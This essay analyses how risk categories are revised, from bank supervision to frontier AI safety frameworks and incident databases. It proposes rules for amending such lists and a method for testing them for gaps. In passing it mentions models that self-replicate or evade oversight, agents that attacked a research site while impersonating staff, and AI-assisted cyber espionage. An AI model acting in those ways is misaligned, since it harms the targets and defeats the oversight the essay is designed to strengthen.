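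Reputation risk also had a history of misuse. In 2011 the FDIC published a list of merchants it associated with high-risk activity, which included ammunition and tobacco sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Critics said examiners used such lists to push banks into dropping legal businesses, and the FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Hill (2020), a law professor, argued in *Regulating Bank Reputation Risk* that the category invites this kind of political use. An examiner who disapproves of a customer can nearly always imagine bad press about the bank serving that customer.

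Credit Suisse is the best evidence on the other side. After years of scandals, customers withdrew a net 110.5 billion Swiss francs from the bank in the last three months of 2022. Its main capital ratio still looked healthy at the end of that year, at 14.1%, but the bank needed a rescue the following March. A supervisor could have classed the withdrawals as a liquidity problem, which supports the agencies' argument about existing channels. But liquidity figures show withdrawals only after they have begun. An examiner who was allowed to consider the scandals themselves could have raised the matter earlier.

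A Senate bill to remove reputation risk from supervision passed the banking committee in March 2025 on a party-line vote of 13 to 11. Both sides argued largely from examples. It would have helped to count the times supervisors had faulted a bank on reputation alone, and to check how many of those banks later lost money for the reason the supervisors gave.

On balance, the agencies had a fair case for at least narrowing the category, because examiners had used it to judge lawful customers and could not show that their judgments were accurate. The order of events was worse than the decision, because the OCC stopped examining for reputation risk more than six months before it sought public comment on a rule. By then, comments could influence the wording of the ban but hardly the choice to remove the category.

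### Five versions in five months

AI companies amend their lists much more often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, roughly one every five weeks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It is not strictly required to explain why, although it usually does.

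Some explanations for changes to the list are good because readers can dispute them and check them again when models improve. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided. A model that reached the threshold would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it had first described did not justify those safeguards.

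The biggest revision, in February, is less satisfactory. GovAI notes that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without giving a reason. Anthropic had been actively assessing cyber operations but had never made them a formal category. GovAI guesses that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's page of past versions has marked-up comparisons for the three updates that followed but none for this one, so readers had to find the removed risks themselves.

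It is also hard to tell which changes are minor. In April, Anthropic described its new wording for the automated-research threshold as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but it wrote in the policy's changelog that the new wording "involves some substantive changes". Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in July, and by November it was telling investors that it had met the threshold. There is no sign that either rewrite was meant to delay meeting it. But a company that revises a threshold while its models are approaching it will look as if it is trying to put off meeting it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is.

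Anthropic already keeps better records for another kind of list, its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals it has finished or changed. One goal was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The entry includes the goal's original wording, its target date (1 January 2027), the date Anthropic completed it (6 October 2026) and the date Anthropic removed it from the current list (19 October). GovAI would have found the answer to its question in a similar entry for cyber operations.

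### Google's merger and its early-warning levels

Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In the latest, from April 2026, it merged misalignment, which had been a separate, exploratory category, with machine-learning research. It also introduced lower thresholds for significant harm, called "tracked capability levels". A model that reaches one gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to that harm.

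The early-warning levels are an improvement, as the GovAI researcher says, because under earlier versions most duties began only at the threshold for severe harm. The researcher also finds them vague. Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, although that is the only difference between its two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One plausible reason for the merger is that a model that does much of a company's research is also the model best placed to interfere with it, so the two dangers call for similar safeguards. Flynn and colleagues had already moved partly in this direction in September 2025, when they extended safety reviews for advanced research models to large internal deployments. But a model that isn't very good at research could still learn to evade oversight, and it might get less attention in a merged category.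 The new early-warning level for stealth partly covers this case.

Google added a short note about the new version to its September 2025 announcement instead of issuing a press release. In the note, Google explains the early-warning levels but doesn't mention the merger, and the GovAI researcher can only presume why Google made the change. Google also doesn't say in its new governance section who makes which decisions or who could block a release, so outsiders don't know who approved it.

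### Lists written into law

California's SB-53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These requirements apply to the framework a company uses to comply with the law, which at Anthropic is a separate document from its main policy. The EU's code of practice also requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, but the developer sends it to the regulator and need not publish it in full.

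The law's own definitions are much harder to change. Only California's legislature can amend the definition of catastrophic risk, including the minimum harm it requires. Each year from 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions of who the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

| List | Who approves a change | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The Board, after consulting the Trust | Must record differences; reasons are customary |
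| Google's framework | Google doesn't say | California requires a justification for material changes |
| Frameworks under the EU code | The developer | Yes, to the regulator |
| SB-53's definition of catastrophic risk | California's legislature | None beyond open debate |
| The OCC's risk categories | The OCC | Binding rules need public comment; a change to the handbook doesn't |

Defining risk categories in a statute stops a company from dropping an inconvenient one, but it can also keep an outdated category in force for years. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by fixing the list's purpose and a minimum set of categories in the statute and letting a regulator add others by rule. The regulator should need the legislature's consent only to go below the minimum.

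### The White House standards

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover alignment and capabilities, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

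In December the companies agreed to five commitments with dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

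The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could usefully influence the standards during that month. Or the companies could write standards they already meet, and the auditors would confirm compliance.

It is also unclear whether there will be one set of standards or six. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean either. The companies have separately agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. If the January standards are six private documents, nobody will be able to compare the audits. The accord also does not name manipulation or automated AI research among its risks. The companies should publish at least the risk categories in their standards and the procedure for changing them,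 neither of which would help an attacker.

Nobody outside the companies has clear authority over this list yet. On the day he and AI CEOs signed a voluntary safety pact, Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

Congress could create a federal examiner for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026), describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

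| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator's evaluations and blocking power, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because its evaluators would work inside the companies as examiners do at the largest banks. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic rewrote its policy five times in less than six months, so the regulator would need the power to update any list in the bill before starting to use it.

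None of the three would override stronger state laws, so companies would still face several lists. OpenAI wants a single list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, under which Congress would turn the main state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. That would spare companies some duplicated work. But California acted before Congress did, and under OpenAI's plan no state could do that again, even if the federal list had a gap.

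*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of development. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun working with embedded evaluators and so would find that requirement easier to meet than a rival that hasn't. That advantage is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

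### A rule for amending the list

The rule below could work for a company or a regulator. It makes adding a risk to the list easier than removing one, because a needless category wastes some staff time, while a missing one can leave a serious danger unexamined.

1. **Entry.** Anyone on the staff, an outside auditor or a supervisor can propose a risk. It gets a provisional place if the proposer can describe a believable path to serious harm and point to one piece of evidence, such as a test result or a near miss. It doesn't need a reliable measurement yet. The person in charge of the list answers within 30 days, or within two days after a serious incident.
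2. **Exit.** A risk leaves the list only if the path to harm has closed, if the head of another category accepts the danger in writing, or if two years of records show that the category changed no decision and missed nothing. Before the removal, staff go through past incidents and note which ones the shorter list would have missed.
3. **Reviews.** The whole list comes up for review on fixed dates, every six months for frontier AI. A serious incident, or a model that crosses a threshold, brings the review forward. Provisional entries need a decision within a year, so that they don't pile up.
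4. **Reasons.** Each change appears with the old text, the new text, the reason and the names of those who approved it. If a threshold has moved, the notice says which current models are above the old line and which are above the new one. Sensitive details can go to the supervisor alone.
5. **Sign-off.** Someone outside the affected team approves every change. Loosening or removing a category also needs the consent of someone outside the company, and a public agency asks for comments before it removes a category of its own.
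6. **Models already under way.** A model that is in training or testing when a threshold is loosened stays under the old one.

Replacing the tests behind a category should also count as a change, because a company can loosen a threshold as effectively by choosing harder tasks as by rewriting the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the tasks in one of its autonomy tests and later admitted that its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The company believes the new tasks were better, and it may well be right.

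Under this rule, the American agencies could still have removed reputation risk. They would first have had to publish the count of old findings and invite comments, and the examiners responsible for liquidity would have had to agree to treat scandals as a warning sign. Google's merger would probably have needed only a paragraph of explanation. Anthropic could have dropped nuclear weapons by arguing that fissile material remains the real obstacle. Dropping cyber operations would have been much harder to justify, because within a few months its own models were breaking into real systems.

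The rule lets a company add or tighten a category at once and explain afterwards, so only loosening has to wait for the outside signatory. This reduces the risk that a slow review leaves the company working from an outdated list. If the signatory takes three months to read a proposal to loosen a threshold that is too strict, the company may still lose some time. It can limit the loss by proposing changes well before a model gets near the threshold, which is also when people will find its reasons easiest to believe.

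The sign-off is the weakest part, because a company usually chooses and pays its outside auditor. Anthropic lets its Trust approve the choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports, and a company could do the same here. It would be better for a public supervisor to sign off, if Congress creates one. Until then, the auditor should at least have a fixed term that the company can't cut short because the auditor refused to sign off.

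## Testing a set of categories for gaps: a worked example

A rule for amending a list is useful only if somebody brings evidence of a gap. A regulator or auditor can collect such evidence by taking real events that other people have recorded, trying to place each one in a category, and looking at those that don't fit.

1. Pick a source of events that doesn't use the list under test, and fix the rule for drawing events before reading any of them.
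2. Write down what each category includes. Ignore the harm floor for now, because hardly any real event reaches it and every list would score zero.
3. Have two people sort the events independently. Each gives an event one main category, or "none", and notes any other category that fits.
4. Calculate coverage (the share of events with a category), overlap (the share that fit more than one) and agreement beyond chance.
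5. Compare each category's share of testing effort with its share of events or harm.
6. For every event left over, ask whether the same chain of causes could do harm on the scale the list is meant for, and whether somebody else already deals with it.

### Twelve events from the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of alleged harms and near harms from AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 108 entries the database added between November 2025 and January 2026, numbered 1254 to 1361. Taking every ninth entry gives twelve events. One of them, 1335, dates from 2023, so 1337, the next entry from 2025 or later, replaces it.

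The two lists are OpenAI's three tracked categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement) and the four risks in the EU's code of practice. Deepfake scams are the hard cases because the EU code's manipulation category covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and an advertisement that cheats a few thousand people may or may not fit. The assignments below are illustrative. Reviewer A reads manipulation broadly, and Reviewer B requires signs of an organised campaign.

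| Entry | What reportedly happened | OpenAI, both reviewers | EU code, A | EU code, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1254 | A deepfake of a Thai news anchor promoted a fraudulent investment | None | Manipulation | None |
| 1263 | A Chinese state-linked group used Claude Code for cyber espionage | Cybersecurity | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| 1272 | AI-made videos of home intruders led to dozens of Dutch police call-outs | None | None | None |
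| 1281 | People in Hyderabad came to harm after following ChatGPT's medical advice | None | None | None |
| 1290 | Fake news sites and deepfaked Maltese ministers promoted a fraud | None | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| 1299 | Bodycam footage contradicted an immigration agent's ChatGPT-written report | None | None | None |
| 1308 | A machine-learning textbook cited works that don't exist | None | None | None |
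| 1317 | A deepfake of Elon Musk promoted a diabetes treatment | None | Manipulation | None |
| 1326 | Robotaxis added to gridlock in a San Francisco power cut | None | None | None |
| 1337 | A robotaxi carried an undetected person in its trunk | None | None | None |
| 1344 | Fake images showed the broadcaster Kate Garraway with an invented partner | None | None | None |
| 1353 | A face-recognition app used by US immigration officers misidentified a woman twice | None | None | None |

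OpenAI's tracked categories cover one of the twelve events. The EU code covers four on A's reading and two on B's. The one event that both clearly cover involved a tool made by Anthropic. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and would have covered none of the twelve.

On both lists, each event here fits at most one category, unless a reviewer also counts the espionage as loss of control because the tool worked largely by itself. Overlap is more common among later events. In October 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Under the EU code, this could count as cyber offence, loss of control and perhaps manipulation.

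A broader list would score better on coverage. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks into five areas, including "Information Integrity Risks" and "Critical System Risks", which together would cover most of what the other two lists miss, such as invented citations and stalled robotaxis. But the three scams would each fit two areas, since they are both crimes and false information. Widening the categories easily raises coverage, but a category called "harm from AI" would cover everything and wouldn't help anyone decide what to test. High coverage is useful only if overlap stays manageable and the reviewers agree.

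### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who answer "none" most of the time will often agree, even if they interpret the categories differently. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Under the EU code, reviewer A used manipulation three times, cyber offence once and "none" eight times. Reviewer B used manipulation once, cyber offence once and "none" ten times.

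Observed agreement = 10 ÷ 12 = 83%

Agreement expected by chance = (3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 8 × 10) ÷ (12 × 12) = 58%

Kappa = (83% − 58%) ÷ (100% − 58%) = 0.60

This is "moderate" agreement on the usual scale, but changing a single label can move kappa a lot. If B relabels the Thai video as manipulation, kappa rises to 0.82, or "almost perfect". If B instead decides that the Maltese fraud isn't manipulation, kappa falls to 0.35, or "fair".

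OpenAI's list has a much better kappa, 1, but that score depends on a single assignment. Suppose B applies OpenAI's harm floor by mistake and marks the espionage as "none". The reviewers still agree on eleven events out of twelve, but B now answers "none" every time, so chance alone would produce the same agreement and kappa is 0. Kappa means very little when a list covers almost none of the events. An auditor should publish the doubtful cases along with the score. The argument about the Thai video is more useful than the number because it shows that the EU code needs a sentence on whether fraud counts as manipulation.

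Real reviewers also disagree a good deal. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act and 0.31 for the severity of harm. The researchers also tried eight language models as reviewers. On the EU risk levels, four of them agreed with the humans' final answers less than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the human level, but the researchers tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions. Once a model has passed a trial on fresh events, it could sort a large sample cheaply.

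Twelve events are enough to demonstrate the method but not to clear a list. With one covered event in twelve, OpenAI's true coverage of the database could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. Small gaps are also easy to miss. If some kind of harm makes up 5% of all events:

Chance that a sample of 12 misses it = 0.95¹² = 54%

Chance that a sample of 60 misses it = 0.95⁶⁰ = 5%

A regulator should therefore draw at least 60.

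### Which of the leftovers matter

Most of the uncovered events don't belong on a list of catastrophic risks. Road-safety agencies already investigate robotaxis, and an invented love affair may hurt the broadcaster but won't cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI also notes that its wider safety work deals with many harms below its floor, so someone may still be working on an event that is missing from the list.

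The medical advice in Hyderabad is harder to dismiss, because its harm grows with the number of users. Take 500 million users, roughly ChatGPT's weekly total in April 2025, and assume for illustration that one in 100,000 is gravely injured each year after following bad advice:

Grave injuries = 500 million ÷ 100,000 = 5,000 a year

That would reach OpenAI's minimum of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If the true rate were one in 10 million, the total would be 50 and the matter could stay with the product team. We can't estimate the rate from this incident, but somebody should find it out. The incident is the best candidate for a missing category among the twelve, and it resembles the sycophancy fault that OpenAI's release tests failed to catch.

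### Comparing effort with harm

AI companies don't publish how they divide their testing effort, so the second column below is illustrative. An auditor would fill it in using staff hours and computing budgets. The ratio is the share of effort divided by the share of events.

| EU code category | Effort (illustrative) | Events, A | Ratio, A | Events, B | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 40% | 0% | None | 0% | None |
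| Loss of control | 25% | 0% | None | 0% | None |
| Cyber offence | 30% | 8% | 3.6 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Harmful manipulation | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Not on the list | 0% | 67% | 0 | 83% | 0 |

Manipulation gets less than its share of effort whether or not the disputed scams count as manipulation. But if B also rejected the Maltese case, the category would have no events and therefore no ratio.

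Counting events treats a small fraud like a large one. Among the 108 entries, a British widow lost $600,000 to a romance scam that used a deepfaked actor, and the owner of a play school in India lost about $1,080 to a scam that used a cloned voice. Each counts as one event, though the first loss was more than 500 times the second. Weighting events by harm fixes this but adds another source of error, because people disagree about severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports from spot checks that around 20% of incidents may have an automated severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

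The ratio is most misleading for weapons. Forty per cent of the effort goes to a category with no events, which might mean that the effort is wasted, that it is working, or that the disaster hasn't happened yet. If experts put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people at 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year and the effort would look modest. At 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year. No incident database can supply that probability, so the ratio is a fair guide to moving effort between common harms but not to cutting work on rare ones.

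### How each source shapes the sample

Any incident archive has its own categories, which determine what it includes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event in which AI helped cause harm or nearly did. It normally excludes forecasts, failures that stay inside testing, and demonstrations of an attack that nobody has used. A robot swinging dangerously counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

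These rules suit an archive of harm, but they skew the test. A model that refuses to help a would-be poisoner leaves no entry, so a category with good safeguards looks empty. Slow harms, such as grid engineers who gradually lose their skills, have no single event to record.

The editors' choices also affect these percentages. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 groups 148 new entries by theme. Eleven concern agents and cybersecurity, so OpenAI's tracked categories would cover at most about 7% of the entries, close to the 8% in the small sample. Another 25 concern political influence, which would raise the EU code's coverage to as much as 24%, even without counting any scams. But 14 of those 25 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some election videos there and looked for more. Excluding those 14 entries, the figure is 16%. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters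 as measures of how often harm occurs.

Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. The "Quantum AI" investment fraud, which has run in many countries since about 2020, has its own entry. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, also lists a separate entry for one of the fraud's deepfakes, of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys. Atherton and McGregor's rules allow separate entries when both are useful. An auditor should merge such entries before sampling, or a much-reported fraud will count several times.

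The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news reports instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated stories. Harm means injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A model that escaped its controls but caused none of these harms would therefore be only a hazard. The monitor may also record the same event twice if articles about it appear more than four days afterward.

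An auditor who uses the OECD's monitor should sample only incidents, because including hazards makes the test circular. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* counts a company's published warning as a hazard. The warning is about dangers the company already examines, so a list like the company's would easily cover it. A company that published nothing would add no entry.

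The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its researchers assembled these from earlier classifications, so a danger that nobody had written about would be missing there too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the subdomains to entries from the AI Incident Database, so it can't serve as a second, independent sample. It also puts each incident in only one domain, which hides overlap between domains. The tracker shows no more than three incidents in any year in the socioeconomic and environmental domain. That low count probably reflects the method, because job losses and pollution are rarely single events caused by one AI system. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly notes that harm people can observe directly is easier to detect and has cleaner data.

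The repository is still useful as a checklist. An auditor can see which subdomains the sample missed and draw a few extra events from each. The MIT pilot did something similar when it took one incident from every domain. The extra events should stay out of the coverage figure, because they don't reflect the mix of events in the database.

### Would the test have worked on banks?

We can check the method on banking because we now know which risks mattered there. The table sorts eight failures and large losses by the Basel II categories, although some of these banks were under other versions of the rules.

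| Bank | Pillar 1 categories | Pillar 2 categories | Would the Pillar 1 measure have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | None | Liquidity, strategic | No |
| RBS, 2008 | Credit, market | Liquidity, strategic | No, it expected to meet its requirement |
| HBOS, 2008 | Credit | Liquidity, strategic | No, its ratio was above Barclays' |
| Wachovia, 2008 | Credit | Strategic | Hardly, since home loans had a low weight |
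| Washington Mutual, 2008 | Credit | Liquidity | Hardly, for the same reason |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Market, operational | None | Yes, until the bank changed its model |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | None | Interest rate, liquidity | No |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | None | Liquidity, reputational | No |

Pillar 1 covers five of the eight events, and the two pillars together cover all eight. Every event fits at least two categories, so reviewers who had to choose just one would often disagree. The full Basel list would have passed a test of coverage alone, yet its measures gave a clear warning in only one case. Reviewers therefore also need to check, for each covered event, whether the category produced a warning beforehand and whether anybody acted on it.

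The effort ratio does better. Liquidity played a part in six of the eight events and strategy in four, and neither had a capital charge under Pillar 1. That would have pointed an auditor to the right places. (These are well-known failures, chosen with hindsight. A proper calibration would include banks that survived, to see how often the test raises a false alarm.)

The test would have given a much worse result in Britain in early 2007. The famous recent disasters, Barings and Daiwa, would have counted as operational risk, and liquidity would have had few or no events. An auditor who trusted the ratio might have recommended less work on liquidity a few months before the run on Northern Rock.

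### Asking experts before they see the list

The British authorities couldn't have learned about the risk of a run from past events, but they apparently did from the war game of 2004. An AI auditor can add a cheaper version of that exercise. The auditor asks perhaps ten people, among them a virologist, a grid engineer and a fraud investigator, to write down, step by step, how AI could lead to severe harm in their field. They do this before they see the list of categories, as should some of the testers in a company's own search for new risks. The two reviewers then sort these failure paths as they sorted the events, and calculate a separate coverage figure for them.

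Splitting the experts into two groups that don't talk to each other gives a rough idea of how much they have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose, for illustration, that one group describes 12 paths, the other describes 10, and 6 appear in both:

Estimated number of paths = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

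Paths described = 12 + 10 − 6 = 16

About four paths would remain undescribed. If only four appeared in both groups, the estimate would rise to 30 paths, and the experts would have described 18 of them. The method assumes that the groups think independently and that all paths are equally easy to imagine. Experts read the same papers and worry about the same famous scenarios, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

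An expert's path is also weaker evidence than an event, because a vivid story can contain an impossible step. The auditor should have a second specialist mark the least likely step in each path and say what evidence would show whether that step is possible. A path that passes this review can go on the list provisionally.

### Checking that the attention is real

A list of categories can cover every event and every imagined path even if nobody does the work it calls for. OpenAI, for example, promises to review its research categories periodically and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that recommends safeguards. An auditor could ask for the dates of those reviews since April 2025, the names of the people who did them, and any decisions that followed.

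The auditor should take the effort figures from staff hours and computing records, because a policy can more easily overstate the effort. If a category has a named owner and 5% of the planned budget, but the records show two test runs in a year, the auditor should use the two runs as the figure.

The auditor can also send a made-up incident report through the company's ordinary reporting channel, with only a senior manager knowing that it is a test. The report might describe a model that talked several users out of seeing a doctor. The auditor then records how long the report takes to reach someone with authority to act, and which category it is put in. If it is still in a shared inbox three weeks later, the company has a gap, even if its list of categories covers this kind of incident.
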